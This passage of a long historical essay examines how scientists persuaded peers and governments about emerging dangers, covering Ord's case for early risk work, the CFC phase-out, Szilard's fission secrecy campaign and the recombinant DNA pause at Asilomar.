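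Ord gives four reasons for starting early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Skills and political influence are worth more to someone who has longer to use them. Effort can also multiply, and he thinks an early hour spent recruiting others could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. He is least sure of this last reason, because the examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most.

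Ord considers it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He offers no data for these guesses.

Persuading sceptical experts mostly helps a research field grow and influences its direction. A professor who comes to take a danger seriously can train students and review grants for decades, and will still be useful if the danger takes an unexpected form. A detailed safety rule, like research on a specific problem, may be aimed at the wrong thing. This suggests persuading experts early that a danger deserves study, and leaving most of the details until the technology is clearer.

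Ord makes an exception for some technical work, which he accepts has to come early to find out whether a risk is credible and to earn the subject enough academic respect to attract other researchers. This work may be most of what it takes to persuade sceptical experts, because many of them will not discuss a danger until somebody has worked out how it could happen. He also warns that a movement can grow too fast, which may change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

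Ord's schedule relied on having plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. His later essay, *Broad Timelines*, argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for that uncertainty. If the date might be close, leaving all the technical work until later is risky. The order he proposed is easier to follow when the lead time is more certain. The scientists who warned about mirror life, for example, said it was at least a decade away.

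### Rules that fix the wrong thing

Early rules can miss their target for the same reason early research can. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research wrote clumsy definitions, and researchers' advances easily fell outside them. The article predicts that this will happen most in loosely defined fields, including AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each name covers many activities with different dangers, so a rule about the whole field can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

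Nanotechnology has drawn complaints of both too much precaution and too little. In *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late* (2014), Hilary Sutcliffe, who ran a think tank on responsible innovation, reports that many people thought the field had suffered from too much precaution, with companies losing out to countries that took a different view. But she notes that thousands of products containing nanomaterials were already in use while scientists, after decades of effort, were still working out how to measure the particles and assess their hazards.

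The law review article also argues that the dilemma is less severe than Collingridge suggested. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators may know enough to act early. For example, they don't have to wait for a new kind of engine to spread to learn how its exhaust affects people's lungs. Late control has also worked better than Collingridge expected. He regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but the article counts reactor safety as a success because a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. It does so despite the Chernobyl disaster, to which it attributes about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths.

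The article describes research that might itself be catastrophic as the case where knowledge is weakest and control is strongest. Scientists had little evidence and disagreed about whether recombinant DNA or the new particle colliders posed any danger. But public funders could attach conditions to grants or withhold money until a review was finished, and the researchers belonged to small groups whose members knew one another. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade experts before a technology leaves the laboratory. According to the article, however, the good outcomes so far may have been luck.

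Genus and Stirling object instead that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma and ignore the rest of his work. They also argue that his approach of moving in small, correctable steps fits badly with problems such as climate change that call for fast and far-reaching action. They add that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but didn't explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful interests.

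Collingridge expected experts to disagree and thought society relied on them too much, which casts doubt on persuading them as a goal. Genus and Stirling want technology governance to expose disagreements instead of producing a consensus. Agreement among leading specialists could otherwise hide a shared mistake, as it did with lead. But outsiders can't scrutinise a danger they have never heard of, and when only a few specialists understand it, those specialists have to take it seriously first.

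### The reversal of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a hard test of the dilemma, because the industry was already mature when the warning came. Chemists working for General Motors identified them as refrigerants in 1928. They didn't burn and were barely toxic, and manufacturers later sold them for spray cans, foam and cleaning electronics. By 1972 the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

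The fullest account is *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who took part in what followed. They report that few scientists publicly supported the warning at first. Manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. Makers and users of refrigeration equipment kept denying the science until 1988.

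Even so, in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs. By 2017 the parties had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controlled. Several conditions made this possible although CFCs were already a mature technology.

The most important factor was probably that CFCs had substitutes. About half of the ozone-depleting emissions in 1974 came from spray cans, mainly deodorant and hairspray, which could use other, often cheaper, propellants. The American company SC Johnson switched and advertised the change, and most of its competitors followed before the United States banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. European manufacturers continued to claim that no alternatives existed, although the products they exported to America no longer contained CFCs.

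CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. American regulators discussed a total ban but took no action, partly because adequate substitutes were hard to find, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. DuPont, the largest producer, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for less than two dollars a kilogram. Most buyers could afford that, since the gas is a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

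The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone had about a quarter of the market. Almost all the countries that made CFCs signed the treaty, and its trade restrictions gave the others a reason to join. A treaty on something that thousands of small workshops could make would have been much harder to enforce.

Judging by its public statements, DuPont was late to accept the need for deep cuts. In 1988, after the treaty was signed, its president, Richard Heckert, wrote to the US Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions, in a letter quoted by BBVA OpenMind. Governments had agreed to act before persuading the largest producer, so a sceptic's agreement is not always necessary if somebody else can change the rules.

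People often credit the Montreal Protocol to the discovery of the ozone hole, which probably did speed up the negotiations. It did so because an earlier warning had already produced the science and a place to negotiate. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) gives much of the credit to the decade of research after 1974, when scientists showed that CFCs were building up and breaking down in the stratosphere. Thirty-four countries agreed on a framework for a treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The Open University's *Working with our environment* notes that negotiators agreed on the protocol before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and that some of them say the hole played little part.

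The treaty was easy to correct, much as Collingridge recommended. Its first limits were weak and covered only CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Governments could tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improved, and they did so through five amendments and six adjustments between 1990 and 2016.

CFCs therefore show that late control can work (the right-hand column of the table). The delay still did harm. Andersen and colleagues expect the ozone layer to take until the end of this century to recover fully, well over a hundred years after the warning. Control still worked after thirteen years of argument because the damage built up slowly and would eventually repair itself.

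A related warning came while the technology could still be changed and there was no established industry to dismantle. In 1970 and 1971 scientists argued that exhaust from planned fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Andersen and colleagues say this concern influenced the decision to shelve the American plans. Only a few Concordes and Soviet Tupolevs ever flew. But Congress stopped funding the American airliner in 1971, amid complaints about its cost and noise, four years before a major government study confirmed the threat to ozone. The project might well have ended without the warning.

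An atomic bomb would have been harder to give up than either. A government that wanted one had no harmless substitute, and would have had reason to work faster if it learned that an enemy was building one.

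## Did Szilard's warnings to fellow physicists change the course of the atomic bomb?

Leo Szilard's warnings changed what physicists published about nuclear fission, but they probably had little effect on who built an atomic bomb or when. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, started his efforts about as early as anyone could have. He first tried to keep the knowledge from spreading, then urged the American government to use it, and finally tried to stop the government from dropping the bomb.

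### Five years without a mechanism

After reading about Rutherford's speech in September 1933, Szilard realised that an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. If both neutrons split further nuclei, the number of splits would double at each step, and about 80 doublings would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. But nobody knew of such an element. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists had the wrong mass for helium.

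Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which he dictated around 1960, describes how he took the idea to the British physicists George Thomson and Patrick Blackett and "couldn't evoke any enthusiasm". The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 Szilard wanted for testing the elements one by one.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He later gave it to the British Admiralty because only the government could keep a patent secret, and he said he didn't want the idea to become public. The historian Alex Wellerstein gave Katja Grace another explanation in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). He thinks Szilard hoped military experts would examine the idea and pay for research. According to MIRI, Grace's study of Szilard found his purpose unclear and concluded that the patent achieved neither aim.

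In 1935 Szilard also proposed to Lindemann at Oxford that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes his prediction that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found the idea of secret science alien.

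The physicists who doubted Szilard were right about the reactions he was proposing at the time. Wellerstein told Grace that people in 1934 and 1935 took him for "kind of a crank", perhaps accurately. On 21 December 1938, Szilard gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann were finding barium in their uranium that month, and Szilard reinstated the patent in January.

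It may be fortunate that nobody gave Szilard the £2,000. If a British laboratory had discovered fission in 1935, Germany would have had several more years to work on a bomb before the war. Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard was later glad, for this reason, that he hadn't begun his search in Britain. Wellerstein isn't sure the search would have succeeded, since Szilard planned to begin with elements far from uranium.

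### The appeal of 1939

The discovery of fission supplied most of the missing mechanism for a chain reaction. Physicists now needed to know how many neutrons, if any, a uranium nucleus released when it split. Szilard wanted to keep the answer from Germany, so he had to persuade the few people likely to find it to keep it secret. The first was Enrico Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York. But Szilard spent a week or more in bed with a cold, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had talked about chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington.

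Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The figure relies on Szilard's memory about twenty years later, and it referred to a chain reaction, not a usable bomb.

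If Szilard remembered correctly, he and Fermi disagreed less about physics than about how to act on a one-in-ten chance. Szilard said they both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Szilard and Fermi still disagreed about secrecy after the evidence improved. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons using a gram of radium, which Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Fermi's group found them too, but Fermi believed that scientists had a duty to publish. A long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller, who both wanted secrecy, didn't change his mind, but he agreed to go along with the majority and ask the Physical Review to hold the papers.

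Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was running a similar experiment. Szilard had written to him on 2 February that he might later cable a proposal to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission and asked for help for a refugee scientist, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in Nature that fission released neutrons.

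Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons each fission released. If that number averages *n*, at least one of the *n* neutrons must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, so the reaction can lose up to a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of them. The Columbia physicists estimated that *n* was about two, so the reaction could lose at most half its neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. The true value is about 2.5, so it can lose up to 60%.

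By early April Szilard and his friends had persuaded almost everyone else who mattered. The physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan: physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Blackett, who had been unenthusiastic about the chain reaction in the early 1930s, supported the plan in Britain. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future results. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that fission could produce a bomb or that physicists could keep it secret.

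Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish. Weart lists his group's reasons, and few of them had to do with how dangerous a bomb would be:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- His group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and needed to publish first to raise money for it.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group.
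- They expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- They had read a mistaken press report that American scientists had already announced their result.

Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard had persuaded Fermi to comply, but had not got him to persuade anyone else.

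After the refusal, Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, decided to let the papers appear. Szilard believed a misunderstanding contributed to this decision. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results and assumed they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. With 3.5 neutrons per fission, a reaction could lose 71% of them and still sustain itself. Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest a few years earlier, decided to warn the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research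 programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

He says the plan came "within an inch of success". That is fair if success means an agreement, but the agreement would probably have gained only a few months. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after learning of fission. Badash and colleagues found that the possibility of a terrible new bomb was common knowledge in 1939. The German army also had more than one informant. *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* mentions Nikolaus Riehl, a former student of Hahn and Meitner who worked for a company that traded in uranium. With war so close, even a few months might have mattered, but the delay would have held up the British as well.

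### Censorship by consent

Once the war began, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States carried on. In February 1940 Szilard sent the Physical Review a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He was also using the paper to put pressure on the government, and had suggested to Albert Einstein that it should be published unless officials acted. In April he asked those officials to organise secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

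In May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay his paper. But on 15 June the Physical Review printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

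Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then talked at length with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner about secrecy. He got himself appointed to lead a small committee on uranium at the National Research Council, and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, authors would submit papers on fission to the committee, which would show sensitive ones only to a few researchers. He expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government involvement.

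Breit's plan relied on a few editors instead of a promise from every physicist. Like the 1939 plan, it protected authors' claims to have been first. The main difference in June 1940 was that France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The defeat of France was a warning about Germany, though it added nothing to what physicists knew about fission.

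The censorship seems to have kept fewer secrets than its organisers hoped. According to Ord, German physicists worked out the plutonium route independently in July 1940, about two months after Turner. Soviet physicists overlooked the neptunium paper for three years, but they noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that this led Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues to press Moscow harder to take the weapon seriously.

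### The graphite secret

The strongest claim for Szilard's success concerns one measurement. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons, because the reaction stops if it loses too many. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi didn't publish.

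In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how far slow neutrons spread through graphite before being absorbed. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), he got a characteristic distance of about 35 centimetres, when the correct value is about 50. Other things being equal, absorption varies with the inverse square of this distance, so Bothe's graphite seemed to absorb about twice as much as it should have. The Germans gave up on graphite as a moderator and turned to heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. They depended on a plant in Norway that Allied bombers and saboteurs repeatedly attacked, and they never obtained enough heavy water.

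Weart argues that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it could have prompted the Germans to reconsider graphite. British experience supports him, since physicists there also measured graphite wrongly and rejected it until the Americans told them about the mistake.

However, Soviet physicists had already published a correct assessment of graphite in the Physical Review in 1940, and Ord found no sign that the countries that needed it noticed. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention, but German physicists might still have missed it or trusted their own measurement.

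Bothe may also have been right about the graphite he had. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the wartime reports and concluded that his graphite contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi considered. They argue that the Americans succeeded because they could make graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke, not because their physics was better. According to a summary by EPJ, whose journal published the study, both sides used incorrect values for how carbon interacts with neutrons. Rudolf Peierls, who worked on the British bomb, also defended Bothe's measurements in an article quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), saying the impurities were too small to detect chemically.

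If they are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's value only that better graphite existed. They would still have had to find out what was wrong with their own and make a purer kind in quantity (the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes). That would have been hard, though nobody has shown that German industry couldn't have done it.

Even a working reactor would have left Germany far from a bomb. Peierls said the German physicists never carefully estimated how much material a bomb needed, and so tended to overestimate its size. Ord adds that they seem not to have thought of the kind of uranium bomb the Americans built, and that they stacked uranium in inefficient layers until February 1945. Hitler's persecution of Jewish scientists had driven out many of the best physicists. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Germany could not have separated uranium on the American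 scale. The American programme cost about $1.8 billion and employed 125,000 people at its peak. The German army withdrew from its country's project in early 1942 to concentrate on weapons it could use sooner.

Withholding the number was still sensible. To use invented figures, suppose that publication had a 50% chance of leading the Germans back to graphite, that they then had a 30% chance of making enough of it, and that a reactor would have given them a 10% chance of a bomb before the war ended. Secrecy would then have reduced the chance of a German bomb by 1.5 percentage points. Even a small reduction would have justified delaying one paper, because a German bomb would have done enormous harm. Grace also judged that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project.

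### Persuading people to build it

While Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet, he was also trying to interest the American government in fission. In July 1939 his calculations on graphite looked promising, and he worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and Wigner went to see Einstein, who had never heard of a nuclear chain reaction but understood at once. Einstein was famous and known to President Roosevelt. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* also quotes Szilard's view that most scientists' real fear is to "make a fool of themselves", a fear he thought Einstein lacked.

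Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, and in October Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army officer said that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale wins wars. Wigner replied that, if so, the army's budget could be smaller. The officer told the physicists they could have the $2,000 they wanted for graphite. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

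Wellerstein doubts that the timing of the bomb would have changed much if Einstein had never written to Roosevelt. The navy was already looking into fission, and he suspects a similar committee would have formed anyway. He calls this speculative and acknowledges that the committee may have kept some scientists from taking other war work. Ord gives Szilard more credit for starting the government's commitment. Wellerstein's view seems stronger because the committee did so little. By 1941 American scientists had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

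British physicists changed the Americans' minds. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. They wrote a secret memorandum to the government instead of publishing. A British committee studied the problem and sent the United States a report in 1941, but Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and took the results directly to Lawrence. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, was persuaded too, and by late 1942 he had secured approval for full production. Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million on its bomb programme in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

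The British calculation persuaded sceptical experts with a good technical argument, and this led to the bomb. People who thought a bomb was terrible but impractical had no reason to build one. Once they learned it was practical, their fear of Germany gave them a reason to hurry. The calculation is therefore a clear example of an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. Szilard did not see this as a failure at the time, because he thought only an American bomb could deter a German one.

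Grace agrees with Wellerstein that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. She thinks Szilard had more success with secrecy, since he kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to do the same. When MIRI published her study in 2015, it noted that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the physicists' system of review gradually became the government's. He told Grace that his interpretations were stronger than usual, though he did not expect serious historians to find them very controversial. The physicists had expected the secrecy to be temporary, but it became permanent, and American officials later used it against scientists who criticised nuclear policy.

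### Appeals to governments

By 1944 anyone who wanted to restrain the bomb had to persuade governments rather than physicists. In May Bohr urged Winston Churchill to consider telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt listened sympathetically in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to look into Bohr's activities in case he leaked information to the Russians.

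In January 1944, Szilard was not yet opposed to using the bomb. He told Bush that the world would hardly accept strict control of uranium until atomic bombs had been used in the war and the public understood their power. He changed his mind as Germany's defeat approached and his original reason for building the bomb disappeared. Other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were also starting to think about the bomb's future. CERN Courier explains that they had solved most of their main technical problems by then. The project now depended on them less, which gave them time to debate the bomb but also reduced their influence over it.

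In spring 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. President Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes thought the bomb might make the Russians easier to deal with. He also asked how Szilard expected Congress to pay for further atomic research if it saw no results from the $2 billion already spent. Szilard had wanted to keep the bomb secret until the government had a policy for it. He later decided that Byrnes had a point, because a government under no pressure wouldn't have made a policy.

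The director of the Chicago laboratory responded to the row over this visit by appointing a committee under the physicist James Franck. In June the committee recommended demonstrating the bomb before any military use. Four physicists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, rejected the idea and wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The government therefore had expert support for the course it was already following.

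In July Szilard circulated a petition against bombing Japan. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) estimates that between 65 and 150 people signed one of its drafts. Many workers could not have signed because General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had not let them know what they were building. Teller meant to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but Oppenheimer convinced him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Groves held on to the petition until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and it never reached Truman.

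Szilard drafted the petition to put the scientists' moral objection on record. He did not expect it to stop the bombing, because he thought the government had already made up its mind. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had decided to use the bomb well before then.

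## Did persuasion bring about the recombinant DNA pause, and did the pause matter?

Biologists brought about the recombinant DNA pause largely by persuading one another. The pause probably prevented no disaster, because the danger turned out to be very small. The people who had to be convinced ran the experiments themselves, so unlike the physicists of 1944, they could stop without asking a government.

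Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. Researchers usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s, some researchers feared that a harmless microbe would acquire genes for causing cancer, making a toxin or resisting antibiotics, then escape from the laboratory and spread.

### A telephone call about a tumour virus

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would make copies for her to study. In June she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on the 28th to object.

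Pollack suggested carrying the genes in something that couldn't grow in a gut bacterium, and reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the fullest account of these events, describes the call. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and oversaw the rules that eventually followed, so he was well informed but not neutral.

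Berg was annoyed by the objection and found it hard to believe, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Time's *DOOMSDAY* gives his reasons. Countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and some early batches of polio vaccine had contained it by accident, apparently without harming anyone. This was good evidence about the virus, but it didn't address Pollack's worry that a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes could spread them through the population.

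Berg then asked other scientists what they thought. He visited virologists at the NIH, in a building dedicated to researchers who had died of infections they caught at work. Andrew Lewis, one of the virologists, remembered Berg admitting that some of the people he had consulted thought there was a line nobody should cross until they knew more. Berg also talked to Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had taken part in discussions about biological weapons. By the end of 1971 Berg had decided to postpone putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*. He telephoned Pollack with the news and asked him to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses.

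Pollack's call had also changed Mertz's mind. She had studied at MIT, where one of her teachers lectured on the misuse of genetic engineering, and after the course she told Berg she would not continue with the project. This account comes from *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), which is based partly on her recollections. The experiment might have lapsed anyway, because the colleague who first joined the virus's DNA to bacterial DNA left for another university in 1972. Yet in June 1972 Mertz made the same kind of molecule by a much easier method. She could have been the first person to clone a gene, but when someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the molecule into bacteria, she said she had destroyed it in a steriliser because of the hazard.

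Pollack later said he would probably have explained the danger away if it had concerned his own work. Berg noticed the same habit in his colleagues, who thought their own experiments were safe but had doubts about other people's. If that is typical, an expert's judgement of their own project needs checking by someone who understands the work and has no stake in it.

The conference on tumour viruses took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing cancer in people. Lewis said they left less worried. Berg nevertheless had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all had been exposed to it. Nobody was ill, but the result showed how poorly an ordinary laboratory contained its viruses.

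### From one laboratory to a whole field

Berg's decision bound only his own group, so others could still go ahead. John Morrow, another of his students, had watched Mertz give up her project and looked for a gene that would worry people less. He chose a frog gene of a type that all organisms have. By October 1973 he, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had got bacteria to copy it. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset that his group had lost the credit for being first. Pollack's objection changed which genes scientists cloned first and who cloned them, but it doesn't seem to have slowed the field much.

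That June, Boyer had told a Gordon Conference, an informal summer meeting, that he and Cohen could join DNA from different sources and grow it in bacteria. "Now we can combine any DNA," somebody called out. Two researchers from Cambridge in England asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, which took about half an hour on the last morning. The participants who were still there voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the problem, and to publish the letter.

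The new technique prompted this second warning, which did not depend on Pollack, so some official review would probably have followed even if he had never called Berg. His call may have mattered more to the choice of who led the review. Singer suggested Berg, who had already given up an experiment of his own. Berg was also established in his field, whereas the French physicists in 1939 had doubted a plan that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of theirs.

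Berg and six colleagues met at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter, published in July, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of work until they had better estimates of the hazards or better ways of containing them:

- making new plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they didn't already have;
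- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses.

The letter asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975. According to Grace, the signatories kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

Getting the letter signed took some bargaining. Cohen learned that the group at MIT had included no specialist in plasmids, his own subject, and threatened to write a rival letter with Boyer. Berg invited him to sign the group's letter instead, and eventually also asked Boyer and two Stanford scientists. Adding them brought in the people whose work the pause would interrupt and removed the risk of a public split.

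Some scientists changed their plans at once. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum and promised to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. In France, a government research agency applied the pause when it reviewed grants. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson wrote to Nature that he wished the statement were less pompous. A word missing from the version the journal printed made it look as if the Americans had banned his long-standing research.

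Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that all scientists observed the pause, though many were dismayed by it. Grace reaches the same conclusion and notes that nobody enforced the pause. Berg had an interest in reporting full compliance, but neither Fredrickson nor Yi mentions a breach. The pause was also easy to observe, since it covered two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months.

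### What moved the doubters at Asilomar

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, with about 150 scientists and 16 reporters. Serious objections began on the second day, when a panel on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions. Anderson asked which panel members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little experience.

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called for the pause to end without the categories of restriction that the panel wanted. He had signed the 1974 letter, and Singer stood up to ask what had changed in six months. Watson had earlier taken the hazards seriously. When a colleague at the 1973 conference suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer, Watson answered that the dead could easily include people who had nothing to do with the research.

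Lederberg worried that the panel's proposals would become law. He was probably not against caution itself, since Berg had consulted him before postponing the SV40 experiment. He seems to have objected more to fixed rules than to a decision by one laboratory, and evidence about bacteria could not have resolved that objection.

The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner did more than anyone to keep the doubters in the discussion. He asked whether anybody believed the work could be done without any hazard, a claim few sceptics would defend. He also promoted "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave the scientists a technical problem to solve, and that night some specialists in bacterial viruses designed a safer virus.

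On the third evening three lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin, who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained how negligence and strict liability might apply in court if somebody fell ill. He mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the scientists' experiments. Fredrickson and Grace both report that the session frightened the audience and made it keener to agree on something the next morning.

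The liability argument persuaded scientists who had not been moved by the biological arguments. Even if they thought the risk was close to zero, they could still be sued or have the government write the rules, so it made sense to agree on precautions to protect themselves. It is hard to tell how many minds the lawyers changed, because no vote was taken before their talks and the organisers had wanted a statement all along.

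The organisers spent that night writing a statement. In the morning Brenner proposed testing the reaction to a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Almost everyone raised a hand. Just before lunch Berg put the whole statement to a vote, and only four or five people opposed it. They included Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, both specialists in bacterial viruses, say they also voted no.

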